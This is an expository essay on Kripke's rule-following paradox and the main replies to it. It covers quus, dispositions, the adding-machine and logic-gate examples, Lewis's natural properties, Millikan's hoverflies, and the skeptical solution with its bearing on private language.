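# Kripke's rule-following paradox: plus, quus and underdetermined values

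## What does Kripke's skeptic ask, and why do the obvious answers fail?

The rule-following paradox is an argument in the philosophy of language that no fact makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another. The American philosopher Saul Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He started from section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where Wittgenstein states the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any course of action agrees with the rule on some reading of it. Kripke presented the argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it, and scholars still dispute whether it is Wittgenstein's.

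Rules are relevant to meaning because both make some responses correct and others incorrect. Someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2" continues correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to an American postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. So if nothing determines which rule people are following, nothing determines what they mean either. The same applies to beliefs and intentions, because the world can match or fail to match their content.

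Kripke's main example is addition. Suppose that Jones has done many sums, all with numbers below 57, and now meets 68 + 57 for the first time. She works out 125. A "bizarre skeptic" tells her that she should have answered 5. He has no quarrel with arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "plus" Jones has always meant a different function, quus (or quaddition), with the symbol ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

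x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Quus is a well-defined function with one value for every pair of numbers, and people could have chosen to use "+" for it, just as they could have chosen to count in base 2. Plus and quus agree on every sum that Jones has ever done. If she meant quus, then being consistent with her past usage requires her to answer 5, and 125 is a mistake. Real adults have added numbers far above 57, but they have done only finitely many sums, so the skeptic can always raise the threshold above the largest number in them.

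The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* (2009) show how odd this is with an example. A customer at a bookstore picks up one textbook for $68 and another for $57 and tells herself that 57 + 68 = 5. This seems false, but if she meant quus by "+", it was true, although she would still owe $125. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But it is logically possible, so if it is false, something must make it false.

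### Why better evidence would not help

The skeptic allows that Jones remembers everything she has done and thought, makes no mistakes in arithmetic, and has full access to her own mind and behavior. She may cite anything she finds there.

We may be unable to answer a question because the evidence is gone or because there is no fact to discover. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning he died, but there was some number. Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. More evidence can often resolve this, but Kripke's skeptic already grants Jones all the evidence there could be. If she still cannot point to any fact that made her mean plus rather than quus, the skeptic concludes that there was no such fact. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a course handout, presents a version in which even God, examining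 her mental life, would not find one.

Most commentators read the argument this way and treat the talk of doubt and justification as a dramatic device. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees. On her view, as Verheggen summarizes it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the skeptic attacks Jones's knowledge that 125 fits the way she used "+" before. Without that knowledge, Jones does not understand "+", and so means nothing by it. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading against Ginsborg. On both readings, the argument's conclusion is about what exists.

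Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the skeptic's argument to two premises. The first is that no facts about me determine that my "+" means addition and not quaddition. The second is that if no facts determine this, then it is not true that I mean addition and not quaddition. It seems that people could have used "+" to mean quaddition, so something ought to distinguish them from us, and most of the debate is about whether anything does.

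So far the doubt concerns only the past. The skeptic has to begin there because he and Jones need a common language, and if "plus" had no settled meaning now, he could not explain what quus is. But he assumes that present meaning is settled only to get started. What Jones means today depends on the same sorts of facts as what she meant yesterday, so if none of them settled the meaning then, none settles it now. The problem is not special to arithmetic. Kripke asks why "table" should not have meant tabair, where a tabair is a table anywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair found there. Few people were thinking of the Eiffel Tower when they learned the word, so their thoughts then do not rule this out. Once the doubt extends to every word, Kripke writes, "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". He finds that conclusion intolerable and offers a skeptical solution,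 which grants that no fact settles what we mean and explains why talk of meaning is still legitimate.

### Answers that fit plus and quus alike

A straight solution would instead identify a meaning fact, which is whatever makes it true that Jones means plus and not quus, or show that the skeptic's argument is flawed. Kripke puts two conditions on any candidate fact. Under the extensionality condition, it must determine the correct answer in every case, including cases she has never met: 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57. Under the normativity condition, it must show how Jones should answer, not just how she will. Without that, her answer of 125 would be unjustified, even if it felt to her like a calculation.

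Her past answers fail the extensionality condition at once, since the skeptic built quus to fit them.

The natural objection, that nobody learns addition from a list of examples and that Jones learned a procedure, fails because the skeptic can reinterpret the words that describe the procedure. Suppose Jones learned to add x and y by counting out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. This gives 125 for 68 + 57, provided that "count" means count. But Jones has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps she meant quount. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which held 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she replies that she meant the result to be independent of how the heap was made, perhaps by "independent" she meant "quondependent". The skeptic can reinterpret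 the column method taught in school, with its carrying, in the same way. *Kripkenstein* also objects to the column method on the ground that many people mean addition by "+" but could not state any such method.

A mathematician might try to rule out quus with a law: for every x and y, adding x to the number after y gives the number after x + y. Quus breaks this law because 10 ⊕ 56 is 66, so 10 ⊕ 57 would have to be 67, but it is 5. However, Jones has also used the word "every" only finitely often, so she may have meant only every number small enough to have come up so far.

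This is the regress of interpretations. A rule for reading a rule is another rule, itself open to a deviant reading. Jones can keep supplying rules, or she can stop at one and insist that it can't be reinterpreted. If she stops, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptic asks why this rule can't be reinterpreted as the others were, and she cannot reply without already having an answer to his original question. Saying that she intended addition doesn't help either, because she would need to say what made the content of her intention addition and not quaddition.

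Jones might say that her instruction was never in words, and that meaning plus has its own feeling, which she knows directly. Kripke replies that even if she had such a feeling, as definite as a headache whenever she saw "+", she could not work out from it that she should write 125. A mental picture would not settle the answer either, though it seems more informative than a feeling. A picture of two heaps sliding together illustrates quounting as well as counting, and Jones would still need a rule for applying the picture to a new case.

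Kripke argues that appealing to simplicity does not answer the skeptic. The appeal is that plus is the better hypothesis about what Jones meant because quus needs a special clause and plus does not. According to the handout *The paradox and the solution* (2020), Kripke replies that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about facts we cannot observe directly. Physicists cannot observe electrons directly, so they prefer the hypothesis that explains their observations most simply. A being who could see electrons would not need to do this. The skeptic claims that even a being who could see every fact about Jones would find no fact that was her meaning plus or her meaning quus. If so, there are no rival hypotheses for simplicity to choose between.

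That disposes of simplicity as evidence. It does much less against someone who makes simplicity part of what meaning consists in. James Shaw, in a chapter that Verheggen introduces, defends a reply of this sort: Jones meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the good answers she had given. Shaw argues that Kripke never considers it, and the electron example does seem to miss it. (David Lewis's appeal to natural properties is a close relative.)

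The meaning of "plus" might instead depend on an object outside Jones's head. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that expressions have senses, which are abstract objects, neither physical nor mental, that fix what the expressions refer to. If "plus" has such a sense, the sense can determine the right answer for every pair of numbers, even though Jones's mind is finite. But Jones has to grasp it. If one sense determines plus, another presumably determines quus, and something about Jones must make it the case that she grasps one and not the other, so we again have to look for a fact in her finite history. The skeptic's challenge also weakens Frege's reason for believing in senses. Frege introduced them to explain how two people can share the meaning of a word, and the skeptic does not grant that they do.

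Two candidates need longer treatment. One is Jones's disposition, or tendency, to answer 125 if asked, and the other is a primitive state of meaning plus, which cannot be reduced to anything else about her. Kripke thought his normativity condition was a large part of the case against dispositions, which is one reason philosophers have argued about the condition so much.

### Does meaning oblige anyone to do anything?

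Kripke objects that dispositions concern what Jones will say. If she meant addition and wants to accord with what she meant, she should answer 125, but she might not if she is tired or careless. Kripke writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

In 1989 Paul Boghossian gave this thought its standard defense. He argued that if "green" means green, then it applies correctly only to green things, and so a whole set of truths follows about how one ought to use it. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss call this the simple argument in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009). Nobody disputes that a meaningful word has conditions for correct use, since a word that was correct whatever one applied it to would be meaningless. The dispute is over whether those conditions imply anything about how one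 ought to use the word.

Whiting defended the step in earlier papers, and in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?* explains what it is supposed to establish. If "red" means red, a speaker ought not to apply it to things that are not red, or equivalently, a speaker may apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is red. Because the principle is about what a speaker may do, it does not require anyone to call every red thing red, which would be impossible. Other considerations can also outweigh it. For example, you should call a blue thing red if that is the only way to save your children's lives.

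The critics reply that classifying uses of a word as correct or incorrect doesn't imply that anyone ought to use it correctly. In *Semantic Normativity*, Wikforss (2001) considers someone who mistakes a cow for a horse and says "That's a horse". The statement is false, but the speaker believed the animal was a horse and chose the right word for that belief, so it is hard to see which rule of meaning she has broken. If she wants to speak the truth, she should call only horses "horse", but that "should" comes from what she wants. Facts about the weather likewise bear on whether she should take a coat, and nobody thinks this makes the weather normative.

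Hattiangadi (2007) argues that the obligation to use words correctly depends on what people want. A genuine duty, even one that a weightier duty can override, does not lapse merely because someone would rather not comply. Yet if neither speaker nor audience cares whether a remark is true, the speaker seems to have no duty to apply "green" correctly. Whiting replies that a speaker who misapplies the word still violates a duty, though not a serious one. Verheggen, in *Was Wittgenstein a Normativist about Meaning?*, takes a middle position, agreeing that the obligations depend on desires but distinguishing meaning from the weather. Rain stops mattering to people who don't mind getting wet, whereas both truth-tellers and liars have to be guided by what their words mean. Glüer and Wikforss are unpersuaded, since a speaker might want only to say something meaningful and not care whether it was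 correct.

The critics seem to be ahead on the narrow question. Both sides sort uses into correct and incorrect in the same way, so Whiting has to show that this sorting depends on an "ought", and his appeal to how people ordinarily use the word "correct" is weak support. Boghossian had joined the critics by 2005.

Hattiangadi holds that the skeptic cannot reach his radical conclusion without the claim that meaning is normative. This has some merit. If meaning carried duties, a single argument would rule out every purely descriptive fact as a candidate for what determines meaning. Without that claim, the skeptic has to refute the candidates one by one, and the failure of several does not prove that the next one will fail.

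But the extensionality condition does not mention duties, and it was enough to rule out past answers, counting and the mathematical law. Glüer and Wikforss, though critics themselves, describe how the skeptic can continue. Suppose someone names a fact about Jones and a principle on which that fact makes "+" mean addition. The skeptic produces a second principle, on which the same fact makes "+" mean quaddition, and asks what makes the first principle the right one. They call this "quussing" a candidate. Some philosophers also read the normativity condition as a demand that the case against semantic duties does not refute. On their reading, Jones's answer must not be blind, so whatever constitutes her meaning plus must be something she could cite as her reason for answering 125.

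### Grue, rabbit-stages and quus

Kripke calls the skeptic's problem "the most radical and original sceptical problem that philosophy has seen to date", yet in the same book he compares it with the work of Quine, Goodman, Hume and Berkeley. The abstract of *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* reasonably lists this among the oddities. Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, American philosophers of the generation before Kripke, come closest to the skeptic's question.

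Goodman's example concerns predictions. A thing is grue if it is green before some future time t and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims disagree about what emeralds will look like after t. Goodman asks which predicates we are entitled to project into the future, and why "green" is one of them and "grue" is not. He assumes that both words have clear meanings, and after t anyone can look at an emerald and see which prediction came true.

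Looking at an object does not answer Kripke's skeptic. In *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, Yablo (2011) asks why "green", as he uses it, should not be true of emeralds that turn out to be grue, and so blue. Everyone can see the stone and agree on its color, and it is still open whether the word, as a speaker meant it, applies.

In Quine's example, a linguist visits a people whose language nobody has translated and notices that they say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, or it might mean rabbit-stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's history. Whenever one is present so is the other, so the speakers' reactions fit both translations. Quine concludes that there is no fact about which is right, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist lacks evidence. He calls this the indeterminacy of translation. But he assumes from the start that only observable behavior can settle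 what a word means. John Searle objected that each of us knows from our own case that we mean rabbit, and a reader who agrees can take Quine's result as a reason to reject his behaviorism.

Kripke's skeptic blocks that escape by inviting Searle to look inward and report whatever he finds, then arguing that it fits quus as well as plus. The skeptic thus argues for the irrelevance of inner evidence, which Quine takes as a premise. The skeptic also asks what Jones ought to answer, while Quine avoids talk of "ought". But *The meaning paradox* gives a reason to doubt that this difference is fundamental, since Quine's claim that there is no respectable reason to prefer one translation to another is already a claim about norms.

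## Can dispositions, machinery, natural properties or evolution settle that plus was meant?

According to a dispositional theory, what Jones means depends on the answers she would give if asked, not just the answers she has given. On the simplest version, she means addition by "+" if, for any numbers m and n, she would respond to "m + n" with their sum. This rules out quus as the skeptic first defined it, because Jones was disposed to answer 125 before she ever met 68 + 57, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. On this theory, someone who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5.

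The finitude problem arises because the skeptic can move the point at which the two functions diverge beyond the numbers we can handle. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls a number inaccessible if we cannot take it in, for instance because we would die before we finished reading it. Exponents let us write much larger numbers, but there is still a largest one we can handle, and we have to define exponents using words that already have a meaning. A quus-like function could match addition up to some inaccessible number and give 5 after that. Jones has no disposition to answer questions about such numbers, so her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition.

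One could ask instead what Jones would say if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that we have no idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the extra brain matter might drive her insane, or even lead her to follow a quus-like rule. If we assumed that the new brain lets her carry out her intentions for "+", we could safely predict that she would give the sum, but what she intends is in dispute.

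Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, thought the appeal to ignorance was too quick. The ideal gas laws describe how gases would behave in conditions that no real gas meets. We don't know everything that would be true in those conditions, but we know that volume would vary inversely with pressure. Some idealizations are illegitimate, though. For example, a tortoise can't overtake a hare just because a much bigger and faster one could. Boghossian had no general account of which idealizations are allowed, and at the time he thought it was up to Kripke to show that idealizing dispositions is illegitimate.

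Simon Blackburn argued that Jones's dispositions can settle the right answer even for numbers too large for her to add. A glass could break in infinitely many places, and we can say that it would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, he thought, the right answer for such a number is the one Jones would reach by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is following a rule, and nobody has yet shown that Jones follows one.

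By 2015 Boghossian had also objected that Jones's case differs from the glass's. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with exactly the physical makeup it has here, but to imagine Jones coping with inaccessible numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that Jones's extended dispositions do not exist, rather than merely being unknown to us.

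I think the universe-sized brain overstates the contrast, because Jones can add on paper. In each column she only has to add two digits and perhaps a carried 1, and the millionth column is no harder than the first. She lacks time and paper, but the glass lacks time too. Her main problem with long sums is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she makes one unnoticed mistake in every 10,000 columns on average. Her chance of getting through a million columns without one is 0.9999 to the power 1,000,000, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. So even an immortal Jones with endless paper would almost certainly give a wrong answer. A dispositional theory can't handle large numbers until it can discount mistakes, and Jared Warren, who defended such a theory in 2020, agrees that the finitude problem depends on the problem of mistakes.

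### Which dispositions are mistakes?

Smith has never learned to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8 of 18, leaves out the 1, and gets 28. We want to say that she means addition and got the answer wrong, but the simple theory implies that she means some other function, for which 28 is correct. This error problem also affects ordinary words. On a dark night, Boghossian would call a cow "horse" if it looked enough like one, so on the simple theory his word "horse" means *horse or cow*.

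People are disposed to make mistakes even when they check their answers, so counting only the answers they would stand by after checking would still include some wrong ones. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, reports that she often miscorrects herself when adding long columns of figures, and that in some conditions she would accept a wrong correction from someone else.

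According to Boghossian's 1989 paper, the dispositionalist needs a property that belongs to all and only the dispositions to use a word correctly. The dispositionalist must also describe this property without mentioning meaning or intention, since doing so would assume what the theory is meant to explain.

Warren proposes that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, such as alcohol, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends toward zero as she answers more questions. Warren seems to state these conditions without mentioning meaning.

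The Stanford entry replies that Jones could have this disposition whether she means addition and answers correctly, or means a quus-like function and answers incorrectly even when sober and rested. It argues that the definition of "normal" could exclude every such quus-like function only by including the condition that Jones means addition.

This is a little unfair to Warren. He proposes that having the disposition *is* meaning addition, so he would deny that the second case is possible. But Smith's case makes the charge harder to answer, because she is clearheaded and gives 28 every time. Warren could say that her habit of not carrying interferes with her cognitive functioning, but it does so only if she is trying to add. For someone who meant the function without carrying, the same habit would be the correct method. So it seems we need to know what Smith means before we can decide whether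 her situation is normal.

Boghossian has another argument against identifying meaning with a disposition. Suppose Jones sees "68 + 57" and is disposed to say 125, but keeps quiet. She has this disposition partly because she means addition by "+". If meaning addition were the disposition, the disposition would partly explain itself. This argument doesn't rule out the weaker view that a person's dispositions fix what she means without being identical to it. He relies on the finitude problem to oppose that view.

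### Asking a machine

Jones might point to an adding machine and say that by "+" she means whatever function it computes. *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* considers this reply, and *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025), a blog essay, sets out the objections. If by "machine" Jones means its program, then someone has to interpret the symbols in both the program and its output. For example, the string 101 is five if read in binary and twenty-six if read in base 5.

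If Jones means the physical machine, it accepts only finitely many inputs, just as she does. Its gears can also slip and its wires melt, and then it gives answers that she would not accept as sums. She will want to say that "+" means what the machine computes when it isn't malfunctioning. But what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, since an eccentric designer might have built a machine that calculates by melting its wires. The skeptic can ask about the designer's intentions just as he asked about hers.

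A single electronic gate shows that the difficulty doesn't come only from finitude or breakdowns. The gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If high stands for 1 | If high stands for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
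| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

On the first reading, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. On the second, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The table covers everything the gate can do when it works, but it doesn't settle which of the two functions the gate computes.

The same reversal affects addition. Suppose that a circuit adds four-digit binary numbers when high voltage stands for 1, starting again from 0 after 15. If high voltage stands for 0 throughout, the same circuit computes x + y + 1, again starting over after 15. Given 2 and 3, it then returns 6. We could test all 256 pairs of inputs without learning which function is the right one.

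### Does a rock compute everything?

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for the much stronger claim that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

Radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it, so Putnam assumes that its exact physical condition never repeats. Let s₁ cover all the conditions the rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, s₂ those in the next minute, and so on up to s₇, which ends at 12:07. Then let a mean being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and b mean being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. With a different grouping, it would match a different automaton. If having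 a mind were just a matter of implementing the right automaton, the rock would have a mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementing an automaton requires more than going through the right sequence once. If the system were in state a, however it got there, it would have to pass into b. Had the surroundings been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have done something else. An automaton may also have a rule that takes C to D, and Putnam's construction doesn't specify what the rock would do in a state it never entered. Putnam has matched one run of the automaton, its trace, and not its structure. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements such a trace over a finite period. A trace isn't enough for Jones, because her past sums are a trace and they fit quus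 as well as plus.

Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objections. Suppose an object contains a clock, which runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. If we group the combinations of clock and dial states suitably, the object satisfies all the "if it were" conditions for any automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

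Adding inputs and outputs helps less than one might expect. If a device that outputs 0 for every input also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing a machine that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the result.

So Chalmers turns to automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules prescribe. A system could still meet these conditions trivially if each region recorded the whole previous state. But with three regions, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers considers even the logical possibility of such a system a flaw in his definition, but no actual rock will meet the conditions.

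This seems to me a good answer to Putnam, but it doesn't help Jones, because the gate passes the test on both readings. Whatever voltages we applied, the output would be right for AND if high stands for 1, and right for OR if high stands for 0. Chalmers says that most systems implement more than one automaton, and that the description we use may depend on our purposes. His view allows this, since it is still an objective matter whether any given description is true of a system. But Jones needs a fact that rules out every function but one.

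### Is plus a more natural thing to mean?

David Lewis thought that people look for the deciding fact in the wrong place, because what a word refers to depends on how natural the candidates are as well as on how people use it. On his view, some properties are objectively more natural than others. Having unit charge is perfectly natural, and things that share it really are alike, while grue things are an artificial grouping. When two candidates fit people's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the more natural one. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

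In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis applied the idea of natural properties to Kripke's puzzle. Adding isn't perfectly natural, he said, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. That makes quadding less eligible to be what someone intends. Jones therefore intends addition unless something about her favors quadding, and nothing does. This account doesn't need dispositions about inaccessible numbers, and Lewis had other uses for naturalness, such as explaining what laws of nature are.

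It is less clear that naturalness applies to functions. Boghossian sees no obvious notion that covers both the natural properties in laws and the "natural" functions of arithmetic. Charge is natural because of how charged things resemble one another and behave, but numbers have no physical behavior.

Lewis might measure a function's naturalness by the length of its definition, but length depends on which words we start with. Imagine a language with one basic word for quus and another for a function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Its speakers would define plus as the first function when both numbers are below 57 and the second otherwise. In their language, plus has a longer definition than quus. Lewis can answer that their basic words stand for less natural functions than ours do, but then he is relying on naturalness rather than length. He acknowledged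 this drawback, writing that "we must pay to regain our naiveté".

A second objection is about how Jones knows what she means. She knows immediately that 125 fits what she means by "+", and we ordinarily take her word for what she means. If the meaning of "+" depends on how natural various functions are, she would apparently have to work it out from her past usage and a theory of naturalness, and it is hard to see why she would be an authority on that.

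I find this objection less worrying. Someone can know that she is thirsty while knowing nothing about the physiology of thirst. Millikan, whose own theory faces a similar question, points out that if we all meant quus, then "plus" would mean quus, and we would say so with the words "we all mean plus". Whatever fixes the meaning of the word in Jones's sums also fixes its meaning in her reports of what she means, so the two meanings can't differ in the way the objection requires. This doesn't fully explain her authority about what she means, but it removes the need for an inference. The doubt about functions is more serious, since without natural functions Lewis has no answer to the arithmetical case.

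### Hoverflies and quoverflies

Millikan uses biological purpose to distinguish what creatures do from what they are supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but hearts have persisted because earlier hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's biological purpose, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. She argues that meaning to follow a rule is ultimately having a biological purpose of this kind. It can't always consist of having instructions in mind, because instructions need interpreting.

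Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He flies in a straight line to intercept a female rather than chasing her current position. He turns through an angle equal to the angle of her image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180°. If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, he turns 130°. He probably doesn't calculate any of this from an inner statement of the rule. He has a mechanism that persisted because it made his ancestors turn this way, and so catch females.

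A male hoverfly's purposes can differ from his dispositions. A blind male has no disposition to make the turn that intercepts a female, but making it is still one of his purposes. Males also dart after pebbles and distant birds, though the mechanism is not for catching birds. Millikan can therefore explain what makes something a mistake without appealing to anyone's intentions.

But selection has had only a finite history, and the skeptic can fit a different rule to it. Suppose no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina at between 500° and 510° per second. Then every successful pursuit also fits the "quoverfly" rule, which is to turn in the usual way unless the velocity is in that range, in which case the fly is to stay put. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a version in which the fly is supposed to destroy itself at those velocities.

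Millikan answers that conformity to a rule must *explain* why the ancestors succeeded, not just fit their history, and the clause about the gap explains nothing. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its wearer warm because of the lining, and its colour is irrelevant. She says the same even if all normal hoverflies have a blind spot in that range and do stay put. No fly ever reproduced because of the blind spot, so it is a limitation and not part of the rule.

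This only works if the quoverfly rule is the hoverfly rule with something added, and the skeptic could choose terms in which the hoverfly rule has the extra clause. Millikan acknowledges this and says she is assuming a distinction between natural properties and grue-like ones, which she regards as common-sense ontology that she has no duty to defend here. So evolution by itself can't answer the skeptic, because Millikan's answer rests on the same sort of assumption as Lewis's. The assumption seems modest for the hoverfly, since retinas, velocities and turns are the kinds of things that appear in scientific explanations anyway.

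Nobody evolved to do arithmetic, so Millikan's account of "plus" also relies on learning. Rats have a mechanism that makes them avoid any taste that preceded an illness. A rat that falls ill after eating soap thereby acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. She argues that humans likewise have general mechanisms for forming concepts, and that these, together with ordinary training in arithmetic, give us the purpose of adding.

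She leaves it to psychologists to say what the mechanisms are and how they get from a schoolchild's examples to addition. We can work out from the rat's mechanism which new purpose follows from a given meal, but without a comparable rule for human learners, we can't check whether lessons with small numbers lead to addition or to a quus-like function. Boghossian's doubt about natural functions also applies to whatever rule the psychologists propose.

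## If no such fact is found, can words still mean anything?

Kripke modeled his skeptical solution, which keeps talk of meaning but gives up meaning facts, on David Hume's account of causation. Hume argued that when one billiard ball hits another, we see one motion and then the other, but never a necessity connecting them. We have seen many such pairs and have come to expect the second event after the first, and our talk of causes expresses that expectation. So we may keep talking about causes, although we were wrong about what such talk reports. This account is the real parallel to Kripke's solution, although Blackburn (1984) points out that Kripke first cites a different part of Hume, which attributes to custom what philosophers had attributed to reasoning.

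Hume thought that a single pair of events, considered apart from all similar pairs, gives us no ground for calling one the cause of the other. Kripke thinks something similar is true of a single speaker.

### When may people say that Jones means addition?

In his early *Tractatus*, as Kripke reads it, Wittgenstein held that a statement gets its meaning from its truth conditions, or what must be the case for it to be true. People understand "the cat is on the mat" if they know it is true when a certain cat is on a certain mat. On this view, "Jones means addition by '+'" needs a fact about what Jones means to make it true, and the skeptic has argued that there isn't one.

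The skeptical solution replaces the question of what would make a sentence true with the questions of when people may assert it and how asserting it is useful to them. The circumstances in which they may assert it are its assertibility conditions.

Jones may answer 125, and say that her rule requires it, with no justification beyond her confidence in that answer. Other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple sums, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 is bizarre, but Smith's answer of 28 to 19 + 19 is less so, because other people can see that she forgot to carry the 1.

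Suppose that nothing in a grocer's shop has ever cost as much as 57 cents. His totals match his customers' totals, and they rightly say that he means addition. Then a customer buys a cheese for 68 cents and a loaf for 57 cents, and the grocer asks for 5 cents. If he keeps doing this and sees nothing wrong with it, the customers will stop saying that he means addition. On Kripke's account, they have stopped treating him as someone whose sums they can rely on, but they haven't discovered a hidden fact about what he meant all along. Counting a grocer as an adder is useful because it lets customers predict roughly what he will charge them.

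Kripke also reads the sentence "If Jones means addition, she will answer 125" as a test that people apply to Jones, although it seems to describe something in her that leads her to the answer. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, describes it as a test for membership in the community of people who use "+" dependably.

Most people pass, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's Wittgenstein treats their agreement as a brute empirical fact. He can't explain it by saying that they have all grasped the same function, because that would bring back the meaning facts he gave up in his solution.

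### Could Crusoe follow a rule?

A Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth might have a word, "green", and one day confidently apply it to a blue stone. We couldn't say that he had violated his earlier intention, because the skeptic has argued that no fact about him settles what he intended. With no neighbors to disagree with him, whatever seemed right to Crusoe would be right, and Wittgenstein says of a similar case that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

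Kripke concludes that nobody can have a private language, one that only its speaker could understand. Commentators had usually looked for Wittgenstein's argument against private language in the passages from section 243 onward, which discuss words for a person's own sensations. Kripke thinks the argument is essentially complete before that. His reading is one of many, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes them all as controversial.

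Kripke doesn't deny that a man alone on an island can follow rules. We can say that Crusoe does, but then we are taking him into our community and applying our tests to him. Kripke's claim is only about a person *considered* in isolation.

Boghossian doubts that the skeptical solution rules out a solitary language. The solution describes the conditions under which we in fact attribute meanings. If those conditions mention a community, it follows that our language isn't solitary, but it doesn't follow that a solitary language is impossible. To show that it is impossible, Kripke would need an account of what following a rule consists in, and he has agreed with the skeptic that there is none.

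Boghossian also argues that our conditions for saying what someone means don't really mention a community. Suppose I may say Jones means addition only if her answers agree with mine. I should drop that requirement if I have good reason to think that drink or old age has made me bad at arithmetic. I wanted her answers to agree with the ones I give *when I add reliably*, which amounts to wanting her to give the sum. So the condition is that Jones has answered most questions so far with the sum, and this mentions nobody but Jones. Kripke can't object to the word "sum", because his skeptic never doubted that 68 and 57 have one.

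A bolder theory would say that the community's dispositions make an answer correct. Kripke rejects this as a dispositional theory on a larger scale, with the same faults. A community, like Jones, can handle only finitely many numbers, so its members might all be following "skaddition", which matches addition for every number that any of them could take in and differs after that. Blackburn argued that whatever seems right to the community would also be right, which was the complaint about Crusoe. Communities can also share mistakes. Boghossian asks what would stop a cow that fools one person on a dark night from fooling 17,000 people just like him.

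Kripke's own solution avoids these objections because he doesn't say what makes an answer correct. But this also leaves him without a good argument against solitary rule-following. Blackburn adds that Crusoe could compare his present use of a sign with his earlier use, which would give him at least some check on himself.

### Does the solution undermine itself?

One way to accept the skeptic's conclusion is to say that all statements attributing meanings are false but useful. Boghossian replies that if they are all false, no sentence means anything, and a sentence has to mean something before it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the appeal to usefulness relies on people complying with a norm, such as calling a grocer an adder only when his totals agree with theirs. The appeal doesn't help, because complying with a norm is following a rule, and the theory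 denies that anyone follows rules.

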